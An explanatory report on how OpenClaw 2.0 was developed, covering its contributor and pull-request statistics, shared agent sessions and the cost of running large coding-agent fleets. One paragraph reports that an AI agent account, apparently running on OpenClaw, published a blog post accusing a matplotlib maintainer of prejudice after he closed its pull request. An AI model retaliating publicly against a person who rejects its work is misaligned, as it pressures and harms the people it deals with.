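# How OpenClaw 2.0 Was Built: 933 Contributors, 16,000 Pull Requests and AI Agents

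## OpenClaw, its maintainers and the 2.0 release

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage. According to the README in OpenClaw's code repository, a local program called the Gateway connects these services to a language model and to the tools the model uses. The owner chooses the model, which may be a commercial service or one that runs on the same machine, and the agent can then manage email, operate a web browser or run commands. Version 2.0, officially v2026.8.1, came out on 30 August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that the installer now detects the ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, access keys and local models a user already has, and that a rebuilt browser app lets people run the whole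 system from one place. Version 2.0 also adds shared sessions on a remote cloud machine, which several people can join or take over with the context intact. The release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, list many other changes, including backups that users can verify before they need them and the option to start a job on a rented cloud machine and later move it back to their own computer.

Hannes Rudolph, the project's community manager, announced the release on OpenClaw's website in a post titled *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*. He credited it to 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and said it included more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes). Until then the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days. This one took nearly seven weeks because a plan to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app grew into a cleanup of nearly everything else. The team also says it increasingly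 used OpenClaw itself to build the release.

### From weekend project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software engineer, started OpenClaw, an AI assistant, in November 2025. He had spent 13 years building PSPDFKit, a company whose software handles PDFs in other companies' apps, and had left after a reported €100 million exit in 2023. Roytburg recounted in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (2026) that Steinberger returned to programming in April 2025, when he found that AI models could do the repetitive parts of coding. The first prototype of OpenClaw took him an hour. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was annoyed that such an assistant didn't exist, "so I just prompted it into existence."

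The developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the software's names through the change history of its README. In the first entry, dated 24 November 2025, the project was Warelay, a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. It became CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot in early January 2026 (at first in capitals), Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. In his post introducing the final name on OpenClaw's site, Steinberger wrote that lawyers for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had asked him to reconsider "Clawd", and that the replacement, Moltbot, had never sounded right. He ran trademark searches before settling on OpenClaw.

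In the same post, Steinberger wrote that the project had more than 100,000 stars (bookmarks that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like) and had drawn 2 million visitors in a single week. He wrote that he could no longer maintain it alone. He had spent the previous few days adding maintainers, who have authority to review, change and accept other people's contributions, and was working out how to pay them. An early-2026 copy of OpenClaw's contribution guide lists only four maintainers, with Steinberger at the top as "Benevolent Dictator", a half-joking title long used in open-source projects for a founder who has the last word. By 26 August 2026, four days before version 2.0, the repository had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 commits, or saved sets of changes, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

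OpenClaw's success was also costing Steinberger money. Roytburg reported that he was losing up to $10,000 a month on servers and had several offers to choose from, including a personal approach from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. In mid-February 2026 he chose OpenAI. Steinberger explained on his site that he could see OpenClaw becoming a large company but did not want to run one, and that he wanted access to the newest models and research. He promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open and independent. Mijares Torres reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberger* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly committed the company to supporting the project in that form. Some critics still asked whether a project that had set out to free people from the large AI companies was selling out to one of them.

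The OpenClaw Foundation had staff before its public launch in July 2026. *OpenClaw Maintainer Activity* (2026), a May report on maintainers' work, lists core staff under the Foundation's name. In its launch post on OpenClaw's site, the Foundation says it is a 501(c)(3), the American category for charitable non-profits, and names ten full-time staff, six in engineering and four in operations. Its major donors are the University of Michigan (the largest), OpenAI, Offline Holdings and the Lobster Computer Company. The post does not state how much any of them gave.

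Much of the support comes in kind. OpenAI pays for inference (running the models), and Blacksmith, which rents out machines for automated testing, supplies test capacity. Red Hat has a dedicated OpenClaw team that includes a core maintainer, and Tencent has added full-time maintainers. A project with ten employees that wanted to copy this arrangement without such partners would have to buy the computing and labour or do without them.

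The Foundation said that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." Steinberger also leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on shared product improvements. OpenAI therefore employs the person with the final technical say, donates to the body that pays the staff, and covers the model bills. The Foundation points to OpenAI's commitment to keep the project independent, and nothing in the record so far contradicts it. OpenClaw's MIT licence offers firmer protection, because it lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code. Dissatisfied contributors could carry on with their own copy, though they would have to find their own money and machines.

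Three other people speak for the project in most accounts of how it works:

- **Vincent Koc** is the Foundation's chief architect. He told GitHub that Steinberger had at first ignored him, and that he turned to security work to get his attention.
- **Hannes Rudolph** handles community matters for the Foundation. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) identifies him as community manager and author of the 2.0 announcement.
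- **Josh Lehman** works at Martian Engineering and appears in the May activity report as a community maintainer. He is not on the Foundation's list of staff.

All of them, Steinberger included, are insiders. They know the work better than anyone else, and they also have reasons to present it well.

### How a change reaches the code

OpenClaw keeps its code in a public GitHub repository that very few people can change directly. Outsiders follow a set process to propose changes, which often begins with an issue, a public note that reports a bug or asks for a feature. The contributor then makes a personal copy of the repository, called a fork, and edits the code there. Next, the contributor opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to add the edit to the original. GitHub shows which lines the edit adds and removes, with room for discussion underneath.

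Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), which builds the program with the change included and runs the project's automatic tests. A maintainer reviews the code and may accept it by merging it into the main code, ask for revisions, rewrite parts or close the request. Most users get the change in the next release, when the project packages the main code under a version number for people to install. People with write access can also put a change into the main code without opening a pull request, which is called a direct commit.

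*The Clawtributor* (Kip, 2026) traces a small fix made in September 2026, after the release of version 2.0. Somebody noticed in a screenshot of the browser app that long names of stored passwords and keys ran into the next column. This led to a bug report and then to pull request #149108, which contained a few lines of layout code and a set of browser tests. On desktop screens, the app now shortens long names and shows the full text when the pointer rests on them, while on phones the names still wrap onto a second line. A maintainer merged the change, and the contributor received the "Clawtributor" role on the project's Discord server.

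Kip is an OpenClaw agent that acts for Ben Welsh and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. The project does not object to such agents in principle, and it welcomes AI-assisted pull requests in its README.

### What a coding agent changes

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes a coding agent when software called a coding harness connects it to files, tools and a terminal. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses, and OpenClaw can also serve as one.

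The agent works in a loop. A person states a goal, such as stopping long names from overlapping the next column. The model requests a search of the code, the harness runs it and returns the results, and the model then requests a file that looks relevant. Next, the model proposes an edit, which the harness applies, and requests a test run. If a test fails, the harness sends the error message back to the model, which tries again. The loop ends when the tests pass, the model reports that it is stuck, or the person stops it. With the right permissions, the agent can also open the pull request and answer the reviewer's comments. The cost depends on the number of tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes.

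Before coding agents existed, a contributor to an unfamiliar codebase first had to learn how it fitted together, which could take an evening or a week. That effort kept out many useful people, but it also worked as a filter, since few would spend a week on a change they did not understand or care about. Because a coding agent removes most of the effort, it also removes the filter.

OpenClaw's maintainers have seen both results. Koc told GitHub that a good share of the first-time pull requests they merged came from people who are not developers and who "just have a specific problem and a need." Lehman described contributors with several hundred pull requests each, who ran what he called automated software factories to search the project for issues. Steinberger now calls all such pull requests "prompt requests".

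A reviewer still has to check whether the reported problem is real, whether the change fixes it, and whether it breaks another part of the program, opens a security hole or repeats a proposal somebody else made last week. The project also has to decide whether it wants the feature at all, since the maintainers will have to look after it for years. Passing tests answers only some of these questions, because a test covers only what its writer thought to check, and the writer may be the same agent that wrote the change. OpenClaw's maintainers use agents to help read the changes too, but a person still has to decide how far to trust the result.

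The imbalance also affects projects that never asked for agents. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps to maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request that was clearly written by an AI. It proposed a minor speed improvement for an issue labelled "Good first issue", a label projects use to point newcomers to manageable tasks. Willison (2026) reported that the account behind it, which appeared to run on OpenClaw, then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. The account later apologized but kept sending changes to other projects. Willison noted some doubt about how far the agent acted on its own, since a person could easily have told it to write the attack. Either way, a small proposal that took almost no effort to send took up Shambaugh's time, first in review and then in a public quarrel.

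Inside OpenClaw, the more ordinary problem is waiting. When Kip's first pull request was merged, four others from the same account were still open. One of them, #105550, proposes a tool that lists unresolved questions in an agent's stored notes. GitHub numbers everything submitted to a repository in one sequence, so more than 43,000 other items arrived between that proposal and the repair to the overlapping names. The delay may have had several causes, and a new feature generally takes more thought than a layout fix. But each of those items also needed a person or a program to decide what should happen to it.

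## What the contributor and pull request counts measure

The headline figures for version 2.0 are OpenClaw's own. It reported 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and more than 16,000 pull requests. In the announcement, OpenClaw also said the release contained "roughly 50%" of all the pull requests the project had ever merged, but it did not explain how it counted any of these figures. TechSpot (2026) repeated the numbers and described the pull requests as merged, which fits OpenClaw's description of the 50%.

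OpenClaw's documentation gives a more exact total of 17,675 "analyzed PRs and commits" in the release, which combines pull requests with direct commits. If this total covers the same changes as the announcement, at most 1,675 of them, a little over 9%, are direct commits. However, the project's software may have recorded some ordinary pull requests as commits. OpenClaw identifies many routine changes by a commit hash instead of a pull request number, but a few of these entries also have a pull request number in the title. For example, the entry for a change that makes a set of tests run on Windows includes #116780.

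Issues and pull requests in the repository share one sequence of numbers, which allows a rough check on the 16,000 figure. The pull requests in OpenClaw's main list of maintainer changes run from #101748 to #133308, a range that covers about 31,500 issues and pull requests. Sixteen thousand merged pull requests would be about half of that total, which is high but possible, especially as some of them will have older numbers.

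### Who counts as a contributor

OpenClaw has not published the rule it used to count the 933 contributors. The closest thing is its release instructions for maintainers and their coding agents, which cover whom to thank in the release notes but not how to calculate a total. The notes must list every merged pull request once and credit its author and any co-authors. If the summary at the top mentions a pull request, it must also thank the people who reported the linked issues. The summary draws on direct commits, but the public notes do not list them. OpenClaw's separate changelog instructions require the notes to keep every "human" thank-you.

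The total could therefore be a count of authors, of authors and co-authors, or of everyone thanked in the notes, including people who reported a bug but wrote no code. These counts can differ widely. OpenClaw's *2026.6.9* (2026), the notes for a June release, thanks six accounts for pull request #93084, which fixed how the program tracks usage in long conversations. That change would add one person to a count of lead authors but six to a count of everyone thanked.

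Even two records of the same release can list different contributors. For #135185, which fixed the sending of Office documents, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* (2026), published on the documentation site, thanks four accounts. OpenClaw's *2026.9.1* (2026), the list published with the code, thanks only three of them.

Some of the accounts do not belong to people. The September list credits @cursoragent, the account of an AI coding agent, on two pull requests (#133888 and #133381), despite the instruction about thanking humans. Kip, the agent on a Raspberry Pi, also uses an account that looks like any other contributor's. The 933 may include accounts like these, and it could include the same person twice if they use two accounts.

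"First-time contributor" has the same problem. Someone who was thanked for a bug report in June, and whose first code went into version 2.0, is new if only code counts but a returning contributor if bug reports count too. By OpenClaw's figures, 61% of the contributors were new and 364 had contributed before. Willison (2026) put the total at 600 contributors in mid-February. If both counts followed the same rule, at least 236 of those 600 did not contribute to 2.0.

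### The pace of merging

Sixteen thousand pull requests over nearly seven weeks is about 330 a day, or one every four to five minutes around the clock. According to the announcement, the release contained "roughly 50%" of all the pull requests ever merged. If the share was exactly half, the project had merged about 16,000 in the previous 230 days, which is 70 a day and about 150 for each of its 106 releases. The daily rate would then have risen almost fivefold. If the share was anywhere between 45% and 55%, the earlier rate was between 57 and 85 a day, and the increase was between fourfold and sixfold.

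The repository held more than 80,000 commits shortly before the release. Projects often squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines all its edits into a single commit. If each of the 17,675 analyzed changes left one commit, version 2.0 accounts for about 22% of the project's commits, compared with half of its pull requests. The pace would then have risen from about 270 commits a day to about 360, an increase of a third.

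The gap has two likely explanations. Maintainers may once have committed much more of their work directly to the main code and later switched to pull requests, in which case part of the fivefold rise reflects that switch. Or earlier pull requests may have kept their separate commits when they were merged, which would inflate the old commit count. The first explanation is slightly more likely because the later releases contain hardly any direct commits. Either way, the fivefold figure does not show that the amount of work rose fivefold.

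The dates are also approximate. According to OpenClaw's *Release policy*, maintainers normally copy the main code to a separate branch for testing before a release, while other work continues on the main code. A change merged during testing waits for the next release unless a maintainer copies it to the branch. The notes for each release cover everything since the previous release's tag, which marks the exact code released. Version 2.0 could therefore include changes merged before the previous release came out and leave out others from late August. The figure of 330 a day is an average over the time between two releases, and only the merge dates would show how many changes went in on a given day.

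Pull request numbers can't replace those dates, because a contributor may wait months for a decision. The September list includes #70002 and #93842, which contributors opened long before most of the pull requests listed around them.

### How much the average hides

The mean is about 17 pull requests per contributor, but it is a poor guide to what a typical contributor did. If each of the 569 newcomers had one pull request merged, the remaining 364 people would average about 42 each. The work was probably just as uneven within that smaller group, since a maintainer who runs several coding agents can produce in a day what a volunteer produces in a month. The contributors Lehman described, who submitted several hundred pull requests each, would also raise the mean, although many of those pull requests may never have been merged.

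OpenClaw has not published a count of version 2.0 pull requests by author. The best substitute is the September list, which has a separate line for every pull request in v2026.9.1. Of 100 consecutive lines starting at #135317, 36 include thanks to someone and 64 do not. Seven of the 36 name the maintainer @obviyus, often beside another name. Three other maintainers, @vincentkoc (Vincent Koc), @RomneyDa and @Patrick-Erichsen, are also named repeatedly in the list.

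At least some of the unnamed work in the September list is by the founder, Steinberger. Another copy of the same release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* (2026), credits his account, @steipete, for pull requests including #135466, #136021 and #136241. Those three have no name in the September list. Not every blank line can be assigned to him, because some pull requests, such as the one that added diagrams to chat (#134913), have no name in either version.

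If the same 36% of pull requests in version 2.0 named someone, that would be about 5,800, or six per credited contributor instead of 17. This is only an illustration, because it applies a small sample from one release to another, but it shows how far the mean could fall if unnamed pull requests were excluded. The mean of six would still include the maintainers who are named repeatedly.

The June list, by contrast, includes thanks to someone for nearly every pull request, often a maintainer as well as the author. Either OpenClaw stopped printing some insiders' names over the summer, or those insiders wrote a larger share of the changes. Either explanation would make it risky to compare contributor totals from June and September.

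Maintainers were busy before work on 2.0 began. *OpenClaw Maintainer Activity* lists 373 commit search hits for 25 May 2026. This number can't be compared directly with the 330 a day, because that report tracks a dozen repositories and counts search hits rather than merged changes. But a small group this active could plausibly have written most of the release.

### What kinds of change the release contained

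Of the 17,675 changes, OpenClaw classifies 6,364, or 36%, as mainly for the people who build and maintain the program. The other 11,311 fall under its user-facing areas, such as installation, messaging and the browser app. The maintainers' share breaks down as follows:

| Type of change | Number | Share of all 17,675 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routine maintenance | 6,016 | 34.0% |
| Fixes | 251 | 1.4% |
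| Documentation | 70 | 0.4% |
| Improvements | 27 | 0.2% |

The routine maintenance entries cover work that few users would notice, such as tidying the layout of test files, removing an unused helper and adding a missing credit to the changelog. Several only refresh the checksums, or digital fingerprints, that the project uses to detect changes in its plugin interface. Towards its end, the list includes numbered pull requests as well as direct commits, so this kind of work also counts towards the headline figure.

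Such work is still valuable. The improvements for maintainers, for example, are mostly attempts to speed up automatic tests, which matters a great deal when hundreds of changes a day have to wait for those tests. But the 16,000 pull requests contain far fewer than 16,000 new features or repairs for users.

The 36% is best read as an estimate, because the sorting is imperfect. The maintainer changes include a fix that stops users from receiving the same final reply twice after a restart (#121507), which sounds like a repair for users. The routine list also contains a change that moves a sidebar button in the Mac app. A program seems to do at least some of the classification, since one of the fixes (#133113) makes the changelog software read a change's declared type before the wording of its title.

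Pull requests vary in size as much as in type. Eleven of the maintainer fixes, numbered between #109508 and #110045, each close a network response that the program no longer needs. They make nearly the same repair in different places, such as the code that deals with Google Chat, Microsoft Teams or the model-running program Ollama. A developer working by hand might well have put all eleven into one pull request. Splitting them makes each fix easier to review and undo, and coding agents make the splitting easy, but it also adds ten pull requests to the count.

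Some changes only fix earlier mistakes, and both the mistake and the fix add to the total. For example, one change restores the browser app's sidebar "after accidental truncation", and another reverts accidental edits to the rules for messages between parts of the program.

### The releases that followed

The next three releases were much smaller. OpenClaw (2026) counted 784 pull requests in v2026.8.2, and OpenClaw's *Release notes* list 1,245 for v2026.9.2. The figures below for v2026.9.1 come from the fuller copy of its release notes.

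| Release | Pull requests | Direct commits | Contributors | Pull requests per contributor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| v2026.8.1 (version 2.0) | over 16,000 | up to 1,675 (estimate) | 933 | about 17 |
| v2026.8.2 | 784 | 10 | 134 | 5.9 |
| v2026.9.1 | 1,186 | 28 | 281 | 4.2 |
| v2026.9.2 | 1,245 | 6 | 232 | 5.4 |

Version 2.0 had about 20 times as many pull requests as v2026.8.2 but only seven times as many contributors. Part of the difference arises because each person counts once per release, no matter how many pull requests they send. Combining the three later releases into one would give 3,215 pull requests. The number of contributors would be between 281, if everyone had taken part in the release with the most contributors, and 647, if nobody had taken part in more than one. The mean would then be between 5 and 11 pull requests per contributor, although nobody had done any extra work.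 A long release like 2.0 will tend to have a high mean for this reason alone.

The totals can also change after they first appear. The other copy of the v2026.9.1 notes, supposedly for the same release, lists 922 pull requests, six direct commits and 241 contributors. It is probably an earlier draft, since it lacks some of the later pull requests in the fuller copy. Its totals are lower by 264 pull requests and 40 contributors.

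### Checks to make before comparing projects

OpenClaw's code history is public, so a reader can replace most of the published totals with better ones. Before setting them beside another project's figures, it is worth doing the following:

- Choose equal periods and count by merge date. A seven-week release and a two-day release are not comparable units, even within OpenClaw.
- Count pull requests and direct commits together, after removing duplicates. Otherwise a project that sends every small edit through a pull request will look busier than one that does not.
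- Apply one definition of "contributor" to both projects. The authors of merged changes are the easiest group to count. Bug reporters deserve credit, but they belong in a separate total, as do accounts known to be run by AI agents.
- Find the median number of changes per author and the share that came from the ten most active authors. Git, the software that stores the history, can list commits by author between two release tags. It cannot show how many agents worked under one person's name.
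- Set routine maintenance aside, then read a random sample of what is left. Fifty changes should be enough to reveal whether a project splits one repair into many pull requests, and how often it is repairing its own recent mistakes.
- Note the date of any published total and keep a copy of the page.

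## How the team wrote OpenClaw with agents, and what it cost

When version 2.0 came out, Steinberger wrote in a post, which InfoQ quotes, that the team had set out two months earlier to "build OpenClaw with OpenClaw". Until then its members had worked in coding harnesses on their own machines. He said that "bit by bit" everyone had moved to team.openclaw.ai, a shared agent that "knows what everyone's working on and orchestrates it all". He described remote computing power as infinite and said that local harnesses now felt like relics. Koc made the same claim: "From UI/UX to local model inference we are now building openclaw with openclaw."

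Rudolph made a more modest claim in his announcement on OpenClaw's site, writing that the team used its own OpenClaw agents, or Claws, "for more of the work" during the release. People then wanted to share tasks or hand them over entirely, but a colleague who took over a task lost everything the agent had already learned about it. The team built shared cloud sessions to fix this. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026), the team now uses these sessions to write OpenClaw's own code. The team therefore built version 2.0 partly with one of its new features, which it cannot have had from the start.

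### What "build OpenClaw with OpenClaw" means

The slogan could mean that OpenClaw coordinated the work, that AI agents wrote most of the code, or that OpenClaw wrote all of it. Anyone thinking of running a project this way needs to know which of these is true.

Steinberger's post directly supports the claim about coordination, at least for the team and by the end of the release. "Everyone" presumably means the people who work on OpenClaw together, a much smaller group than the 933 credited contributors. He did not say how many people had moved by any date or give an example of a decision the shared agent made.

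Agents probably wrote most of the team's own code, although neither Steinberger nor Koc said so in these posts. The local tools that people gave up were already coding agents. The move changed where those agents ran and who could see their work, and we can infer little from it about how much code people had been writing by hand. There is less evidence that agents wrote most of the code from outside contributors. Many use agents, as Koc and Lehman have described, but they chose their own tools, and some may have written their changes themselves.

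The third claim, that OpenClaw wrote everything, goes well beyond what the team said. The changeover was gradual, so some of the release must have come from the older tools. Hundreds of outsiders also sent in changes, and nothing suggests that they worked through team.openclaw.ai.

Neither the announcement nor the two posts gives a percentage of agent-written code. OpenClaw lists two changes in version 2.0 that make agents' work easier to trace. One links pull requests that agents create to public work sessions (#126057), and the other shows on GitHub when a change came from a team session (#129012). Both pull request numbers fall in the last quarter of the range covered by OpenClaw's main list of maintainer changes, so contributors had probably opened most of the release's pull requests before either feature existed. A count of labelled pull requests would therefore be too low. It would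 also miss anyone who used an agent outside OpenClaw.

### From a task to a pull request

OpenClaw's public documentation explains step by step how a cloud session works, but Steinberger's post does not explain how team.openclaw.ai works internally. The documentation describes the product as of November 2026, so some details may be newer than the release, and the team's own installation may differ.

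Suppose a maintainer wants an agent to repair a broken menu in the browser app. The maintainer opens a new session, selects the GitHub repository and chooses where the work will run. OpenClaw's *Cloud Sessions* gives three options:

- the computer that runs the Gateway, OpenClaw's central program
- another machine that the team owns and has connected to the Gateway
- a temporary cloud machine, which OpenClaw rents through a tool called Crabbox.

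An automatic setting can choose among the team's own connected machines, and it prefers the least busy one for sessions that use OpenClaw's coding software. Renting a cloud machine requires administrator rights, presumably because it costs money.

The remote machine downloads the code and creates a separate branch for the session. OpenClaw sends the maintainer's instruction only when the machine is ready. The first start on a cloud machine can take several minutes, according to OpenClaw's guide to the life of a session, but later starts can reuse a saved image of a prepared machine.

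The agent then searches, edits and tests as it would on a laptop. The rented remote machine runs the commands and changes the files, but requests to the language model go through the Gateway, so the model's access keys never reach that machine. The Gateway also stores the conversation and saves the changed files at the end of each turn (one instruction and the work the agent does in response).

Because the Gateway holds the conversation, a colleague can take over a shared session by reading what the agent has already tried and giving the next instruction. If the agent is still busy, OpenClaw queues the message. On machines set up for it, the colleague can also watch the remote desktop and take control of it, which pauses the agent's input. With a local harness, by contrast, the instructions, failed attempts and half-finished edits are on one person's computer.

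A session can also move to a different machine. The Gateway stops any turn in progress, saves the files, shuts down the old machine and starts the new one. It does not repeat the interrupted turn, so somebody has to resend that instruction.

If the agent changes a file remotely while somebody edits the Gateway's copy, the Gateway keeps its own copy and sets the agent's version aside for inspection. A bigger risk is that a rented machine suddenly disappears in the middle of a turn. The finished messages survive, but file changes since the last save may be lost.

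When the repair is ready, the agent commits it and pushes the branch to GitHub. An agent that uses OpenClaw's own coding software can do this from the remote machine. A Codex agent publishes its work through the Gateway, which a person can also do with a "Publish PR" button. The ordinary pull request this creates still has to go through automatic tests and review.

By default, agents that push directly use the installation's shared GitHub identity. If the team worked this way, the account name on a pull request may not show who asked for the change. That is another reason for caution about contributor counts, and it may explain why the team wanted GitHub to show which session a change came from.

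These steps cover sharing and moving work, but they do not by themselves give an agent the overview of everyone's work that Steinberger says team.openclaw.ai has. A team that installs version 2.0 should get the shared sessions, but it may have to build some of the coordination itself.

### The models underneath

OpenClaw works with whichever language model its owner connects, and the release posts do not name the one the team used for version 2.0.

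The team probably used OpenAI's models, since OpenAI employs Steinberger and pays for the project's inference. In the spring the team was running Codex, mostly with GPT-5.5. Steinberger was already using Codex before then. According to the blog xergioalex, which draws on his interview with Lex Fridman, the first prototype connected WhatsApp to Claude, but he did most of the later development with five to ten Codex agents running in parallel.

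The team may also have used other models. One change in version 2.0 (#128131) rebuilt how OpenClaw runs Claude sessions. This shows that the software supported Claude, but not that the maintainers used it for their own work.

Codex also complicates the remark about relics. A cloud session can use either OpenClaw's own coding software or Codex. When it uses Codex, OpenClaw supplies the machine and keeps the conversation while Codex does the coding. A maintainer could therefore have moved to team.openclaw.ai and kept coding with the same agent and model.

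### The Codex fleet of May 2026

The team already ran many agents in the cloud before it moved to shared sessions. In mid-May 2026, Steinberger said that about three people were running roughly 100 copies of the coding agent Codex. The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month, OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger* lists what the agents did.

Some reviewed pull requests or searched new commits for security holes. Others looked for duplicate issues, because hundreds of people may report the same bug in a popular project, each in different words. ClawSweeper, the project's AI-assisted triage bot, was part of this automation. Another group watched benchmarks, repeatable measurements of the program's performance, and posted a warning on the team's Discord server when a result got worse.

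Agents also started work that nobody had assigned to them individually. Some wrote fixes, and some opened pull requests for features that fitted the project's plans. A few listened to the team's meetings and began pull requests for features that came up. This can save time when the team has already decided what it wants. But people also suggest ideas in meetings that they soon reject, and somebody then has to close the pull request.

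OpenClaw itself gained a similar ability at about the same time. The release notes for a late-May test version, *npm openclaw 2026.5.24-beta.2*, list a plugin for meeting notes that can take input from Discord voice calls. It is unclear whether the team's meeting agents used it.

Most of the 100 instances in the May fleet did recurring background jobs, such as checking each new commit, while team.openclaw.ai gave people shared sessions for directing particular pieces of work. Steinberger did not say at release whether the fleet had kept running through July and August, but it probably had, given the number of pull requests arriving.

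### The 30-day bill

The fleet attracted attention because Steinberger posted a screenshot of its OpenAI bill, which came to $1,305,088.81 over 30 days for 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reported that OpenAI covered the bill. GPT-5.5 was the most used model.

Much of the cost came from "fast mode", a setting that gives quicker answers at a higher price. According to Tom's Hardware, Steinberger said turning it off would have reduced the total to around $300,000. The Decoder reported his estimate as a 70% saving, which would leave about $390,000. He may have been rounding. The table gives both versions, with averages calculated from the published totals.

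| | With fast mode (actual bill) | Without it, per Tom's Hardware | Without it, per The Decoder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total for 30 days | $1,305,089 | about $300,000 | about $390,000 |
| Per request | $0.17 | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| Per million tokens | $2.16 | $0.50 | $0.65 |
| Per Codex instance | about $13,000 | about $3,000 | about $3,900 |
| Per team member (three people) | about $435,000 | about $100,000 | about $130,000 |

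A request cost only 17 cents, but a coding agent makes one at almost every step of its work. The 100 instances each averaged about 2,500 requests a day, or one every 34 seconds.

The requests were also long, averaging about 79,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Most of that was probably input, such as code, test results and the earlier part of the conversation, because an agent normally resends much of the same material at every step. A project that wants to spend less should therefore look at what its agents read as well as how much code they write.

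When Steinberger took the screenshot, the account had spent $19,985.84 that day on 206,000 requests, or just under 10 cents each. The average day in the bill cost about $43,500. That day's total may be lower partly because the day wasn't over, but that wouldn't explain why each request cost less than average. The mix of jobs, or the share that used fast mode, must have changed.

The $1.3 million bill was also probably higher than OpenAI's real cost, which was the computing power and whatever else it could have done with it. The bill uses the price OpenAI charges for its models, and OpenAI was in effect charging itself. An outside project would have to pay the listed price or negotiate a discount.

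OpenAI treated the spending as research into how people would develop software if tokens cost nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. When asked about the return on investment, Steinberger said, "I'd say pretty high," because everything the team builds is open source and works with many models. That is a fair argument that other people benefit, but it does not show that 100 agents were worth four times as much as 25. The Next Web compared the fleet's output to that of a mid-sized engineering team but gave no measurement to support this.

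The $1.3 million was not the cost of version 2.0, because the 30 days it covers ended in mid-May, about two months before work on the release began. The team later grew and changed its tools. Dividing the $1.3 million by a number of pull requests would not give the price of each one either, because the money paid for security checks, duplicate searches and reviews of changes that the team may never have merged. Outside contributors presumably paid for their own agents.

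### Spending after the release

Steinberger gave a much larger figure in October, when he told the audience at Cloudflare Connect, a conference in San Francisco, that he had spent $10 million on tokens in the previous month. When they reacted with surprise, he added that not all of those tokens had produced anything useful. The Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenClaw小龙虾之父谈AI智能体* (2026) reported that investors had covered the cost. Cawley (2026), in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, likewise wrote that shareholders had covered it and identified OpenAI as the company that could afford it.

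"The previous month" was most likely September, just after version 2.0. The $10 million is nearly eight times the May bill, but the two may not cover the same work. The bill Steinberger published in May was for a small team working on OpenClaw. In October he was talking about his AI work in general, and he also leads Claw Labs inside OpenAI. The reports do not say how much of the $10 million went to OpenClaw, how many people's work it covered or whether fast mode was on.

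These sums are unusual even for OpenAI. *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the company's researchers averaged about $600 of tokens a day, and that some used more than $7,000. The May fleet used about $14,500 a day for each of its three people. Ten million dollars a month is about $333,000 a day, roughly what 550 OpenAI researchers would use at the average rate.

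The May and September figures fall on either side of the work on version 2.0, and the cost of the weeks between them is unknown. Spending could have risen steadily, jumped when the team adopted shared cloud sessions, or jumped only in September, when Steinberger took on different work. Any total for the release would be a guess, because there are only two figures and they may measure different things.

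### What a project without a sponsor could copy

During the conversation at Cloudflare Connect, the company's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, recalled that Steinberger had once admitted to having an almost unlimited token budget, and pointed out that not everyone in the room had one. Steinberger had joked about his budget in a talk on 30 June, about when the team began moving to the shared agent. He said a shortage of tokens had been his main constraint the year before: "And I fixed that! By joining OpenAI."

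Pike (2026) quoted the joke in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, an account of a small startup that had to cover its own costs. Pike and a co-founder had automated much of their coding, and on some days the co-founder shipped 30 pull requests. Then they found they were spending $10,000 a week on agents, about what Pike thought a good engineer would cost. That comes to roughly $43,000 a month, which is what the May fleet cost in a day.

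Pike's comparison gives a rough test for OpenClaw too. At $10,000 a week for an engineer, the May bill would have paid for about 30 engineers, or seven to nine without fast mode. The agents may have done more than that many engineers could, especially on dull jobs such as comparing thousands of bug reports. But people choosing between agents and staff would need evidence of this, and Steinberger has not published a comparison of the two.

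The shared way of working is much cheaper to copy than the fleet. OpenClaw's code is free, and a project can run the Gateway and its sessions on machines it already owns. By default, a connected machine has room for one session per processor core, so an eight-core computer could in principle host eight. If the project rents cloud machines, it can have OpenClaw shut them down after a set idle period, such as two hours. It then pays only to store a saved copy until somebody sends the next message. The project still has to pay for the models, unless it uses ones that run on its own hardware.

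Moving agents to the cloud can raise the bill even if the price per token stays the same. Pike found it easier to start many jobs at once in the cloud, and harder to notice the wasteful ones. The startup's cloud agents also sent unfinished pull requests to GitHub about ten times as often as agents that people were directing. Each pull request set off automatic tests and further checks by AI. OpenClaw has a sponsor for much of its test capacity, but most projects would have to pay for theirs.

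Within a couple of days, Pike and the co-founder had cut their spending sharply and kept most of their speed. Several of the methods that Pike recommends would suit an open-source project:

- **Give easy jobs to cheaper models.** At the end of June, the models Pike compared cost between $0.50 and $10 per million tokens. This can backfire if a job turns out to be hard, because a weak model may spend a long time producing a wrong answer.
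- **Send the model less text.** Pike's agents had been reading the full output of every test when all they needed was the word "success".
- **Run simple checks early.** An agent that finds a formatting error before it opens a pull request doesn't have to wait for the full tests and then read their logs.
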